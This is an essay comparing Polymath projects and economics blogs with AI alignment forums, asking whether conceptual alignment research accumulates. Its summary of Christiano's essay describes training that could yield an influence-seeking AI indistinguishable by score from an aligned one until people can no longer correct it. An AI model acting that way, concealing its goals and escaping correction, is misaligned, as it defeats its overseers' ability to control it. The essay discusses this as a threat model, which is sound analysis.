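# Online Collaborative Research in Mathematics and Economics as a Model for Alignment Forums

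## Alignment forums and the complaint that their work does not build on itself

Online collaborative research is done in public on the internet, in blog comments, wikis, question sites and shared code repositories, often by people who have never met. Mathematicians have proved new theorems this way since 2009, and academic economists have argued over one another's work on blogs for longer. Researchers in AI alignment, a younger field, also do much of their thinking in online posts and comments. Some of them complain that this work does not build on itself, because each new writer starts more or less from the beginning. The mathematical and economic cases can help us examine that complaint, since results accumulated in some of them but not in others.

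AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Developers can seldom write down what they want, so they train a system on something they can measure. For example, a developer who wants truthful answers may train on users' approval and get flattering ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early nonprofit in the field, described this danger in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) as a machine "getting stuck on some proxy for the real goal". Some alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Other research is conceptual, on questions such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal or how a well-trained system could still go wrong. The complaint that alignment work does not build on itself is mostly about the conceptual research.

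### The forums and how they work

Most public discussion of AI alignment has taken place on three websites, referred to here as "alignment forums". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and readers who came for that subject stayed for the discussion of alignment. In March 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small site for technical work on its own research agenda. Many of its early posts were close to mathematics, such as one on the uniqueness of a decision theory in a class of simple worlds. The LessWrong team built the AI Alignment Forum, which replaced MIRI's site in October 2018. According to *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a substantial portion of the field's research appears there, alongside the usual preprints, conference articles and talks.

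A post on these sites is an essay or research note of any length. Anyone with an account can write one on LessWrong, though moderators screen newcomers and decide which posts reach the front page. Readers comment on posts and reply to each other's comments, so discussions branch. Each post and comment has a score called karma. The front page ranks posts by karma and recency, so even a well-liked post sinks as newer ones arrive.

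The score comes from votes. Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, wrote in *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) that an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this". A table by jimrandomh and others gives an ordinary vote one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma, and a "strong" vote between one and sixteen. Users earn karma from votes on their own writing, so those whose posts have been popular gain more say over what the community sees next. In 2022 the team added a separate agree/disagree vote to comments. It does not affect karma or ranking, and neither kind of vote records whether anyone has checked a claim.

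The Alignment Forum is a more selective layer on top of LessWrong. The two share a database, and everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where outsiders can respond. According to the LessWrong team's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), between 50 and 100 members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Everyone else can submit work and get a decision within three days. By August 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

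*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented the forum as a new hub for technical research and discussion, with a core goal of making it easier for new people to start. At the launch, the developers argued more fully that the field had to coordinate many researchers, at many organisations, who held quite different views about the right approach. They thought that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. They considered the existing sites inadequate because the laboratories' blogs hosted no discussion among the field's 50 to 100 researchers, and on the sites that did host discussion nobody could tell what readers already knew.

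In 2021 the team restated this case in *Welcome & FAQ!* and added the hope that the Forum would become the "archive and library of the field". What the team published about its users suggests that the Forum found it easier to host conversation than to become a library. Before the launch, the team had asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 3 meant once every month or two and 4 meant once every week or two. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, while attempts to explain or summarise research that people had already discussed averaged 3.7. The reading list for beginners also aged badly. One reader who arrived in late 2021 followed it literally, starting with the first item, and found that item a confusing introduction. Another later pointed out that the list contained nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model,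 which had by then become a large part of the field. A member of the team agreed, and had been meaning to fix it for a while. The case against journals did not persuade everyone permanently either. *An Alignment Journal* announces a planned journal whose founders intend to begin with conceptual and theoretical work.

### What it means for results to accumulate

Assessing this complaint requires a definition of accumulation. From here on, results accumulate if they pass three tests: later researchers can find them, can tell whether they hold, and actually build on them without redoing the work.

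Fermat's little theorem, a small piece of number theory, passes all three. It states that if a prime number *p* does not divide a whole number *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. With *p* = 7 and *a* = 3, for example, 3⁶ is 729, which is 7 × 104 + 1. Anyone can find the theorem, since it has a name and appears in number theory textbooks. Its status is known because the proof takes a few lines. Multiplying each of the numbers 1, 2, …, *p* − 1 by *a* and taking remainders on division by *p* gives the same numbers in some order. The product of the multiples therefore leaves the same remainder as the product of the original numbers, although it contains *p* − 1 extra factors of *a*, and cancelling what the two products share leaves the theorem. People constantly reuse the theorem without proving it again, for example to show that 15 is not prime because 2¹⁴ leaves remainder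 4 on division by 15 instead of 1.

Failed ideas accumulate in mathematics as well. For example, the theorem's converse is false, since an odd number *n* need not be prime when 2 to the power *n* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*. The number 341 is a counterexample. It equals 11 × 31, but 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, so 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴ also leaves remainder 1. Anyone can check this in one line of arithmetic, and later researchers know not to rely on the converse. The theorem and its false converse are both checkable claims, meaning that people agree on how to show them wrong.

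Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a good conceptual essay, was among the Forum's most upvoted posts. It tries to replace the familiar picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious machine suddenly seizes power, with two more realistic ones. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Police forces drive down reported crime and companies drive up profit, but these measures gradually stop reflecting what people cared about, until human reasoning no longer steers events. In the second, training searches through many possible patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. People therefore cannot distinguish it from a system with the intended goal by the score alone, and may see the difference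 only when they can no longer correct it.

The essay does well on the first test. It has a memorable title, and more than 200 later posts and comments link to it, some from as late as April 2026. Even so, after writing a twenty-minute explanation of its claims, *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), Sam Clarke remarked elsewhere on the site that a very short, clear summary of the essay "doesn't seem to exist", and supplied one. Another writer had already posted a summary of the essay and its comment thread in July 2020, but it may have been too long for Clarke's purpose, or Clarke may never have come across it.

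The essay does much worse on the second test, though not because Christiano was careless. He asked how often training would produce influence-seeking systems and answered "I don't know", giving reasons on both sides. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and might settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough to scheme. The first picture is even harder to check, because on Christiano's account there may never be a moment when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. That could be true, but it means the evidence would look ambiguous whether or not the story was correct. A reviewer on LessWrong granted that the post had few concrete details but still thought its second part was a good abstract description of what to avert. In February 2024 another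 user argued that the scenario was not an existential risk at all, and there is no agreed procedure for deciding between the two views.

Course syllabuses, literature reviews, surveys of researchers and many arguments link to the essay, so it has clearly been useful. But a link is weak evidence that later work builds on it. Later writers mostly use the essay as a picture of what might happen, which they accept or dispute, and seldom as an established premise from which something further follows. Several also spent their effort restating it, which someone relying on Fermat's theorem does not need to do.

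### Soares's argument that alignment researchers do not "stack"

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Nate Soares, who wrote in 2023, while leading MIRI, that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish the job in about a quarter of the time.

Soares argued that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes have no synergy. In his view, adding John Wentworth, another researcher with a distinct programme, does not much speed up either of them, adding Adam Shimi does not speed up those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlaps with none of the four. Whenever somebody arrives with the skill and drive to push in a promising direction, that direction is a new one. Soares allowed that a leader sometimes finds one or two people who see things the same way, and with good support might go twice as fast.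 But he had tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

Soares did not blame anyone for this. He thought the space of possible approaches was very large, and that researchers needed an intuition to guide them through it. Few people have one, and each new person's intuition is likely to lead in a different direction. Soares thought this was healthy and a common way for fields to begin, but he worried about how long it would make progress take. In a deliberately crude model, every leader's approach would succeed, but only after thirty years of work along that path. The first solution would then arrive thirty years after the first leader set out, however many others joined later. Soares conceded that real paths differ in length, so extra people help somewhat, but much less than in proportion to their number. He concluded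 that the problem probably needs a lot of serial time, meaning years of work that must be done in sequence and can't be shortened by hiring more people.

One commenter challenged the model by assuming that the time each path takes is random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of thirty years. The chance that a single path remains unfinished after *t* years is then *e* to the power −*t*/30, and the chance that all of *n* independent paths remain unfinished is *e* to the power −*nt*/30. The first success therefore comes after 30/*n* years on average, as if the researchers had stacked. This is correct, and it shows that Soares's conclusion does not follow from separate paths alone. But the exponential distribution has the odd implication that a project in its twenty-ninth year is no nearer to success than one that began yesterday. If every path instead needs at least twenty years, followed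 by an exponential wait averaging ten more, one path still takes thirty years on average, but the first success among four paths comes after 22.5 years, and among a thousand after just over twenty. Another commenter, who otherwise favoured running many approaches in parallel, accepted that Soares's point survives if each approach has such a minimum. The dispute about time therefore depends on how long the minimum is, which nobody in the discussion could say.

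Stacking is also a narrower notion than accumulation. Four rivals who never read one another's work might between them reach an answer sooner than one researcher would, without anything accumulating. Another commenter observed that Einstein needed Newton, though the two never worked together. Physics accumulated over those centuries, but no hiring policy would have made it stack. Soares himself raised the possibility that only people who grew up with the failures of earlier approaches can see the workable ones. If so, it matters a great deal that newcomers can find those failures and learn why they happened.

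### Is it the subject or the culture?

Many of the people who replied to Soares agreed that alignment work does not build on itself but disagreed about why. One group attributed this to the subject. Nobody yet knows which approach will turn out to be fundamental, so researchers explore many before converging. Some of these approaches may eventually connect, though the researchers pursuing them cannot yet see how. One commenter wondered what an elementary textbook by all the leading alignment researchers would contain, and thought it would be a bad sign if their insights did not connect at least a little. Another added that newcomers can read what others found in each direction instead of exploring every one again, a benefit Soares had left out. That is a modest form of accumulation, even if nobody's programme speeds up anyone else's.

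Others blamed the forums, at least in part. One commenter mainly blamed the subject itself but said that people on the forums also prefer to reinvent ideas and formalise their own methods, because this is more fun and earns more karma. The commenter claimed that their understanding of agents and predictive systems would have advanced several years faster if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Few people would write a literature review for fun, but academic referees make authors connect their work to earlier research. In a separate discussion, a researcher who published mainly in academic style made nearly the opposite complaint, that most MIRI-style posts on the Forum criticise someone else's framework when they could offer a useful new one, and that social media dynamics reward the criticism.

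These two complaints disagree about what the votes reward, and neither writer offered a count of posts or scores to support the charge. The claim about Friston is a guess about what would have happened in different circumstances. Still, the rules of the sites lend the cultural explanation some support. An upvote means that a reader wants more of the same, which is a reasonable rule, but it gives no particular credit to a post that extends or checks another person's result. No referee on LessWrong asks for a literature review either. Soares's failed attempts are also weaker evidence about the subject than they first appear. Another commenter pointed out that good researchers need not be good managers, and that even professionals should expect several failures before they get a team of strong-minded people to work together.

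What alignment forums could achieve by borrowing from other fields depends on whether the trouble lies in their culture or their subject. If it lies in the culture, better rules, summaries and rewards might fix it. If it lies in the subject, the same reforms may produce a tidy archive of claims whose truth nobody can settle. The essay on failure would be easier to find and understand, but whether it is right would remain an open question. The answer may also differ between kinds of work. A theorem about decision theory on the old Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum can be checked like any other theorem, whatever one thinks of its relevance, while a forecast about how society loses control cannot. The explanation from the subject is strongest for work like that forecast.

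### The cases for comparison

The mathematician Timothy Gowers started Polymath, a series of open research projects, on his blog in 2009. In each project, many people work on one problem by posting short public comments. The first, Polymath1, found a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, and Polymath8 sharply reduced a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, but several others stalled.

MathOverflow, also started in 2009, is a website where mathematicians ask each other research-level questions. Users vote on the answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted.

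Academic economists have argued about research and policy on their own blogs since the early 2000s, often within days of a paper's publication. They have data and shared models, but most of their disputes can't be settled by anything as decisive as a proof. In that respect, conceptual alignment work is more like economics than mathematics.

Six features of these cases may explain why results accumulated where they did. The first is a precise problem, preferably a modular one, which splits into parts that people can work on separately and then fit together. The second is a measure of progress, a number or list that shows everyone how far the work has come, such as the best bound so far. The third is a host who runs the discussion, corrects errors and sums up. The fourth is a set of progress summaries from which newcomers can learn what the group has established, what has failed and what remains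 open. The fifth is questions small enough for one person to answer. The sixth is mechanical checking by a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a proof.

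## A precise problem and a measure of progress: Polymath8 and the projects that stalled

Participants in Polymath8, the project on gaps between primes, tend to explain its success by several things at once. In their retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, counted a clearly defined goal and a metric for incremental progress as a single reason. James Maynard, by then a fellow at Oxford, mentioned clear goals and a modular problem together. A clear goal, a metric for progress and a modular problem are separate properties, and a project can have one without the others.

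A problem is precise if everyone agrees on what would solve it. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, is precise, but before 2013 it had no measure of progress, because nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some finite number, which others could then try to lower. An encyclopaedia is modular, since its authors can write the articles in any order, but it has no precise problem to solve.

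A precise problem does not attract much collaboration by itself. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website on Paul Erdős's open problems. According to Quanta Magazine, he had catalogued nearly 1,000 of them by the time he added a comment function in August 2025. Most comments were sporadic, perhaps one remark that a problem looked hard, but a few problems drew strangers into serious discussion.

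### Prime gaps and admissible tuples

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. The average gap between consecutive primes is about 21 near a billion, and it keeps rising without limit. Small gaps still occur, and mathematicians write H₁ for the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often, or lim inf (*p*ₙ₊₁ − *p*ₙ), where *p*ₙ is the *n*th prime. The twin prime conjecture is that H₁ = 2. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that H₁ is at most 70 million.

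Zhang's proof relies on patterns of whole numbers called tuples. Adding the same number *n* to each member of the pattern (0, 2, 6) gives *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6. When *n* is 5, these are 5, 7 and 11, and when *n* is 11, they are 11, 13 and 17, all of them prime. A pattern is admissible if, for every prime *p*, its members miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by *p*. The members of (0, 2, 6) all leave remainder 0 on division by 2, so they miss 1. On division by 3 they leave 0, 2 and 0, and miss 1 again. Every larger prime has at least five possible remainders, which three numbers cannot cover, so the pattern is admissible.

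The pattern (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its members leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3. One of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3. All three can be prime only if that multiple is 3 itself, which happens only for 3, 5, 7.

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that every admissible pattern, when shifted by *n*, consists entirely of primes for infinitely many *n*. Zhang proved a much weaker result, that if an admissible pattern has at least 3,500,000 members, then at least two of the shifted members are prime for infinitely many *n*. Those two primes are no further apart than the first and last members of the pattern, so the width of the pattern is an upper bound on H₁.

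Zhang took the outline of the argument for the two primes from earlier work by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım. One assigns every *n* between some large *x* and 2*x* a nonnegative weight that tends to be larger when the shifted members look likely to be prime, then estimates the weighted average number of primes among those members. If this average exceeds 1, some *n* has at least two primes among its shifted members, because the count is a whole number.

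Estimating the average requires knowing how evenly primes fall among the possible remainders when divided by many different numbers. When divided by 3, for example, half of all primes leave remainder 1 and half leave 2. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from the 1960s, guarantees this evenness on average for divisors up to about the square root of *x*, just short of what the argument then needed. Zhang extended this range slightly for divisors with no large prime factors.

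### From 70,000,000 to 4,680

Zhang did not try to find the best bound his argument could give. He used a pattern of 3,500,000 primes, each larger than 3,500,000. Any *k* primes larger than *k* form an admissible pattern. If a prime *p* is at most *k*, none of them is a multiple of *p*, so they miss the remainder 0 on division by *p*. If *p* is larger than *k*, there are more possible remainders than members of the pattern, so they must miss at least one. Enough of these primes lie below 70,000,000, a convenient round number.

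A week after Zhang's preprint appeared, Mark Lewko pointed out on the question site MathOverflow that Zhang's bound could be lowered to 63,374,611. Trudgian then lowered it by another 3,500,017 by measuring the width of the block of primes from its first prime instead of from zero. On 30 May Scott Morrison, at the Australian National University, used a computer to find a slightly narrower block that was still admissible, which lowered the bound to 59,470,640. Morrison announced this in a blog post, and other mathematicians began lowering the number further in the comments. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, meant to spend only a few minutes on the problem. His main project at the time looked likely to take months or years, while ten minutes on this one might be enough to hold the world record for a while.

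These early improvements left the 3,500,000 alone. Larger ones came once people had read further into Zhang's paper and started reducing *k*, the number of members that the averaging argument needs. The narrowest known pattern with *k* members is roughly *k* times the natural logarithm of *k* wide, so a smaller *k* means a smaller bound. The participants kept a dated list of records on a wiki page, Polymath8's *Bounded gaps between primes*, which is the source of most of these values:

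| Date | Members needed (*k*) | Bound on H₁ | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's theorem |
| 30 May | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 | Narrower block of primes |
| 31 May | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 | Better numerical choices in Zhang's argument |
| 2 June | 866,605 | 13,008,612 | Tighter control of an error term |
| 3 June | 341,640 | 4,802,222 | Less wasteful way of deriving *k* |
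| 5 June | 34,429 | 389,922 | Best weights of the kind then in use |
| 15 June | 6,329 | 60,830 | Better estimates of how primes are distributed |
| 21 June | 1,470 | 12,042 | Better estimates again |
| 27 July | 632 | 4,680 | Better estimates again |
| 19 November | 105 | 600 | Maynard's new weights |
| Spring 2014 | 50 | 246 | Joint work on Maynard's method |

*Polymath proposal* (Tao, 2013) formally set out the project on 4 June. By then, informal blog comments and short preprints had already lowered Zhang's bound by a factor of nearly fifteen, to 4,802,222. The proposal's two goals were to lower the bound further and to understand Zhang's argument.

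The record was useful because participants also kept track of how far to trust it. On the wiki page, one question mark meant an unconfirmed value, and two meant the theoretical limit of some analysis, which nobody was yet claiming as a record. Participants crossed out values that depended on a faulty computation. On 7 June they withdrew many results after finding errors in a preprint by Pintz, and by the next day they had confirmed corrected ones. Some parts took much longer to check than others. A computer can test whether a pattern is admissible, but people needed about two weeks to confirm an estimate on the distribution of primes that Tao had posted in early July.

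### Five groups in a production line

By mid-June the participants had split into five groups. Zhang's work on the distribution of primes rested on three kinds of estimate, which he called Types I, II and III. One group worked on Types I and II, which required lengthy but fairly standard methods. Another worked on Type III, which depended on deep theorems that Pierre Deligne had proved in the 1970s. A third handled the combinatorics of merging these estimates into one statement about primes. A fourth looked for weights that would give the smallest possible *k* from this statement, and the fifth searched for the narrowest admissible pattern with *k* members.

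Each group could use the previous group's result without following how it was obtained. The merged estimates, for example, came down to an inequality between two parameters. One, ϖ, described how far past the square root of *x* the divisors could go, and Zhang had set it at 1/1168. The other, δ, limited the size of the divisors' prime factors. On 20 June Tao found a better way to estimate certain sums, which gave the condition 148ϖ + 33δ < 1. With δ very small, ϖ could now be almost 1/148, about eight times Zhang's value. By the next day a participant posting as "v08ltu" had confirmed the inequality and calculated that *k* = 1,470 would suffice. Thomas Engelsma, who had computed large tables of narrow patterns more than a decade earlier, supplied a pattern of width 12,042. The provisional record had been 53,774, so one better estimate had cut the bound by more than three-quarters in about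 a day.

The participants later automated much of this. Sutherland and others could add patterns to an online database that kept the narrowest one for each *k* up to 5,000, and a few lines of code converted a new estimate into a new *k*. Someone good at computer search could therefore contribute without knowing anything about Deligne's theorems. The eventual paper was 163 pages, about three times as long as Zhang's, and Tao noted that no participant had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

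This is close to what Soares meant by stacking, since extra people with different skills sped up the work. But by the end of June the groups had improved the Type II and Type III estimates so far that only a better Type I estimate would lower the bound much further. Wouter Castryck, who was searching for narrow patterns, admitted he was somewhat disappointed when the other groups made *k* so small that the search methods were no longer needed.

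The group that did most of the work was also small. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, counted 3,363 posts by 199 people in Polymath8, but found that the most active tenth wrote about 80 per cent of them. Tao estimated that there were perhaps a dozen or two active participants. Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist at ETH Zurich, had followed the beginnings of Polymath from outside in 2009. He thought that what happened then felt closer to a standard collaboration than to the mass effort Gowers had imagined, except that anyone could join at any time. This openness mattered in Polymath8. Kowalski and three colleagues had a much better treatment of the Type III estimates, and one of them, Philippe Michel, thought they would most likely have forgotten about it without an open project to give it to.

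Dividing up a proof also makes it harder to check. Castryck did not follow every detail of the paper, which he found somewhat uncomfortable as a co-author. Kowalski read the entire draft line by line, recomputed every numerical constant, and found only one rather minor mathematical mistake, though the referees later found a few more. He concluded that a paper of this length could have had serious errors if its authors had worked more loosely, without someone like Tao who understood all of it.

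### What the bound did not measure

Tao called H₁ a proxy for technical advance, but it was an imperfect one. When the participants found the best weights on 5 June, the bound fell from about 4.6 million to 389,922, one of the largest drops of the project. Someone quickly pointed out that other mathematicians had already solved the same optimisation problem. Quanta Magazine's *Together and Alone, Closing the Prime Gap* described this part of the work as among the least novel.

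The group also made progress that did not improve the record. In the summer of 2013 it found a way to do without Deligne's theorems, but the best bound it could get this way was 14,950, when it already had 4,680. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians found this more exciting than the record because it made a difficult proof simpler. A group that cared only about the record might not have pursued it, but the project also aimed to understand Zhang's argument, and the wiki page had a separate mark for bounds that avoided Deligne's theorems.

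### Maynard's new idea and the second phase

On 20 September 2013, in *Polymath8*, Kalai (2013) called the project a remarkable success and thought the Polymath setting had seemed to have advantages over traditional ways of doing mathematics. A month later, at a conference in Oberwolfach, Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he soon lowered to 600. He had recently finished a doctorate and had deliberately avoided working on anything too close to the project.

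Maynard's idea came out of a failed paper that Goldston and Yıldırım circulated in 2003. It described a powerful weighting method, but other mathematicians found a flaw within months. Goldston and Yıldırım later repaired the method with Pintz, and almost everyone then worked with the repaired version. Maynard went back to the flawed one and found a different repair. The standard method multiplied all the members of the shifted pattern together and gave the product a single score. Maynard scored each member separately, which gave him much more freedom in choosing the weights. Andrew Granville, his adviser in Montreal, said that specialists could have done this seven years earlier if they had been less sure it was impossible.

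With Maynard's weights, the argument depends on a number M*ₖ*, which measures how well the best weights perform on patterns with *k* members. If M*ₖ* exceeds 4, then for infinitely many *n* the pattern contains at least two primes. Proving this requires only the old Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, so bounding H₁ no longer required the estimates beyond the square root of *x*, which were the hardest part of Zhang's proof and had occupied two of the five groups for weeks.

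The method also proved that, for any chosen number of primes, there are infinitely many clusters of that many primes within some fixed distance, which neither Zhang nor the project had been able to prove. This follows because M*ₖ* grows without limit, roughly like the natural logarithm of *k*, and a pattern must contain three primes once M*ₖ* exceeds 8, four once it exceeds 12, and so on.

Maynard then joined the others for a second phase, Polymath8b. They hoped to lower H₁ by combining the new weights with the estimates from the first phase, but this was difficult. Those estimates allow larger divisors only if the divisors have no large prime factors. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, explains that in the project's approach, the loss from this restriction outweighed the gain from larger divisors when the aim was to find two primes, but not when it was to find three or more.

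Instead, the group made Maynard's computer code faster and ran it on better machines, which brought the bound down from 600 to about 300. Their calculations gave about 3.986 for M₅₃ and 4.002 for M₅₄, so 54 members were enough. They also found an "epsilon trick", which let them use a slightly larger class of weights with a small loss elsewhere in the argument. This reduced the number of members to 50, and the narrowest admissible pattern with 50 members has width 246. Further progress seemed to need enormous computation, and they stopped in early May 2014.

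The group also worked on what would follow from the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which states that primes are evenly distributed for much larger divisors. If it is true, M*ₖ* only has to exceed 2. Maynard's method achieved this with five members, which gave a bound of 12, the width of (0, 2, 6, 8, 12). To improve on 12, the group needed a value above 2 for four members. For weeks their best values rose, from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, so the participants could see that they were making progress even though the bound stayed at 12. The epsilon trick finally raised the value to 2.018 and lowered the bound to 8, although the group had to assume a stronger form of the conjecture. Similar work with three members lowered the bound to 6, the width of (0, 2, 6). A known obstacle, the parity problem, prevents methods of this kind from going any lower.

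### Collective optimisation and new ideas

One could conclude from Polymath8 that groups optimise and individuals have ideas. Tao said something like this to Quanta Magazine, calling Polymath "entirely groupthink" and adding that mathematics also needs people who are willing to work alone and go against conventional wisdom, as Zhang and Maynard both did. The five groups improved each stage of Zhang's argument, but the measure gave nobody a reason to look for a different argument, because a half-formed plan for new weights would not have lowered the record for months.

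Tao, however, reached much the same idea as Maynard independently and at about the same time, while running the project. The epsilon trick was also a real idea, and it came from the group. And no one can count the mathematicians who worked alone on unorthodox approaches to prime gaps in 2013 and got nowhere, since they had no reason to publish. A more cautious conclusion is that the project was very good at finding the remaining improvements to a known argument, but its participants had no comparable way of organising a search for a new one.

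The first phase also remained useful after Maynard's success. Its estimates still helped with larger clusters of primes, although for twelve years the best bound on H₁ did not use the hardest part of that work. In August 2026 Julia Stadlmann combined the estimates with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem to prove that H₁ is at most 240, the first improvement since 2014. This required adapting estimates from the first phase and from her own earlier work to less restricted divisors. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, worked only on the last stage, the choice of weights. Lewulis used the project's published values of M*ₖ* as a benchmark, beat them for patterns of 50 or more members, and lowered the bound for three primes from the project's 398,130 to 31,140. Both mathematicians could find the project's results, rely on them and start where it had stopped, as accumulation requires.

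Stadlmann's bound of 240 is the width of the narrowest pattern with 49 members, so it was the smallest improvement possible. She presented it as a proof of concept and expected the method to go further with more computing power. Weijie Su, a researcher at OpenAI, described how the bound was lowered over the next few days in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. On 3 September Axiom Math announced a bound of 212, Anthropic announced 188, and OpenAI published 186, which Su had obtained with the model GPT-6 Astra. By 4 September Sharifi (2026) had prompted the same model to reach 182, as reported in *Prime gaps at most 182*.

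Su said that the last step, from 188 to 186, had taken the most work, but did not regard 186 as a major mathematical breakthrough, since it made fuller use of an existing framework. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues more generally that mathematicians have long treated proofs as a proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses value when machines can produce proofs without that understanding. A record bound is an even weaker proxy. In 2013 people could hardly lower the bound without reading more of Zhang's paper, so their understanding improved as it fell, but a model can now lower it without anyone understanding more.

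### Projects that fell short

Other projects had problems just as precise. Participants in Polymath4, which started in July 2009, looked for a fast way to find a prime larger than a given number *N* without using randomness. With randomness it is easy, because one can test random numbers until one is prime. The fastest non-random method proved to work takes time roughly *N* to the power ½. Any lower exponent would have been progress, so in principle the project had as clear a measure of progress as Polymath8. But nobody managed to lower the exponent, so the participants couldn't use it to tell which ideas were helping. They did find a faster way to determine whether the number of primes in an interval is odd or even. An odd number means the interval contains a prime, but an even number could be zero. Tao, Ernest Croot and Harald Helfgott published this partial result.

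Polymath5 worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step *d*, one can add the terms in positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on, up to some stopping point. Erdős conjectured that in every such sequence, the sum can be made arbitrarily far from zero by choosing the step and the stopping point.

It is easy to show that the sums cannot all stay between −1 and 1. A sum of an even number of terms is even, so it would have to be 0, and the terms would have to cancel in successive pairs. With step 1, the 9th and 10th terms must be opposite. With step 2, the 10th and 12th must be opposite, so the 9th and 12th are equal. But with step 3, the 9th and 12th must be opposite, which is a contradiction, so no such sequence can have twelve terms.

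If the sums may go as far as 2, much longer sequences are possible, and Polymath5 participants found one with 1,124 terms. This gave them a record to break, but the record did not measure how close anyone was to a general proof. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa showed by computer that the maximum is 1,160, which settled the case of 2 and left every larger number open.

The project stalled in 2012 after 2,586 posts, by Gargiulo and colleagues' count, more than in the successful Polymath1. But its participants had reduced the problem to dealing, in a suitable averaged sense, with sequences in which the term in position *mn* is the product of the terms in positions *m* and *n*. In 2015 Tao was working on sequences of this kind, building on a recent breakthrough by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, when a reader of his blog suggested a connection with the discrepancy problem. Tao combined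 the reduction with the new results to prove the conjecture. The reduction was the project's most useful product, although the decisive idea came from elsewhere.

Polymath7, in 2012, was about the "hot spots" conjecture. The conjecture is that when a flat, insulated plate is heated unevenly and then left alone, the hottest and coldest points end up on the edge in almost every case. The project considered plates shaped like acute triangles. A triangle's shape depends on only two angles, so one plan was to verify the conjecture by computer for many sample triangles and extend each result to triangles of nearly the same shape. This would have made the problem modular, and the range of triangles covered would have measured progress. But the method becomes delicate near the equilateral triangle, where two different heat patterns fade at the same rate. In their retrospective, Polymath wrote that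 the stalled projects generally ran into obstacles that seemed insurmountable and then lost too many participants to continue. Bartłomiej Siudeja later used some of the project's ideas, with permission, in a proof for acute triangles with an angle of at most 30 degrees. Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal proved the conjecture for all triangles in 2020.

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated what he believed was a proof that P is not equal to NP. Roughly, this means that some problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly. Mathematicians and computer scientists discussed the manuscript in blog comments, where specialists in logic, complexity theory and statistical physics could each examine the part they knew. The discussion used the Polymath wiki and a similar format, though it was not officially a Polymath project.

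One objection did not require them to follow every step. Deolalikar argued that a certain logic problem must be hard because its solutions form many widely separated clusters. The solutions of a related problem, XORSAT, form similar clusters, but a computer can solve XORSAT quickly with school algebra. An argument from clusters alone would therefore wrongly imply that XORSAT is hard too. Within about two weeks there was a strong consensus that the errors were unlikely to be fixable.

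This episode had no measure of progress and needed none, because the participants only had to decide whether an existing argument worked. In that respect, it is closer than Polymath8 to what people do on alignment forums. They could also copy its method of applying a general argument to a case where the answer is already known. But unlike people on alignment forums, the computer scientists had such a case and agreed on what it showed.

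All these problems were precise, so precision cannot explain why Polymath8 did so much better. Its measure of progress and its modularity are more plausible explanations, but Polymath8 had both, and a handful of projects cannot show which mattered more. Timing may have mattered as much as either. Zhang had just proved a major theorem whose bound could be greatly improved, whereas Polymath4 and Polymath5 began without a comparable breakthrough. Nobody lowered the prime gap bound from 2014 to 2026, although the problem was as precise and modular as before and the bound still measured progress.

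### How often the method worked

The success rate of Polymath projects is somewhere between a quarter and a little under a half, depending on the count used. Gargiulo and colleagues report that fifteen projects followed the first one, and that six of the fifteen (40 per cent) led to a peer-reviewed publication under the collective name. But they list only five published projects, including the first: numbers 1, 4, 5, 8 and 15. Of these, the paper from Polymath4 appeared under the names of its three authors, and the proof that followed Polymath5 was Tao's alone. Their list also leaves out Polymath14, which published a paper on group theory under the collective name in 2018. Counting only papers under that name, and including Polymath14, gives four successes out of sixteen projects. Adding the first project to the six they report gives seven out of sixteen.

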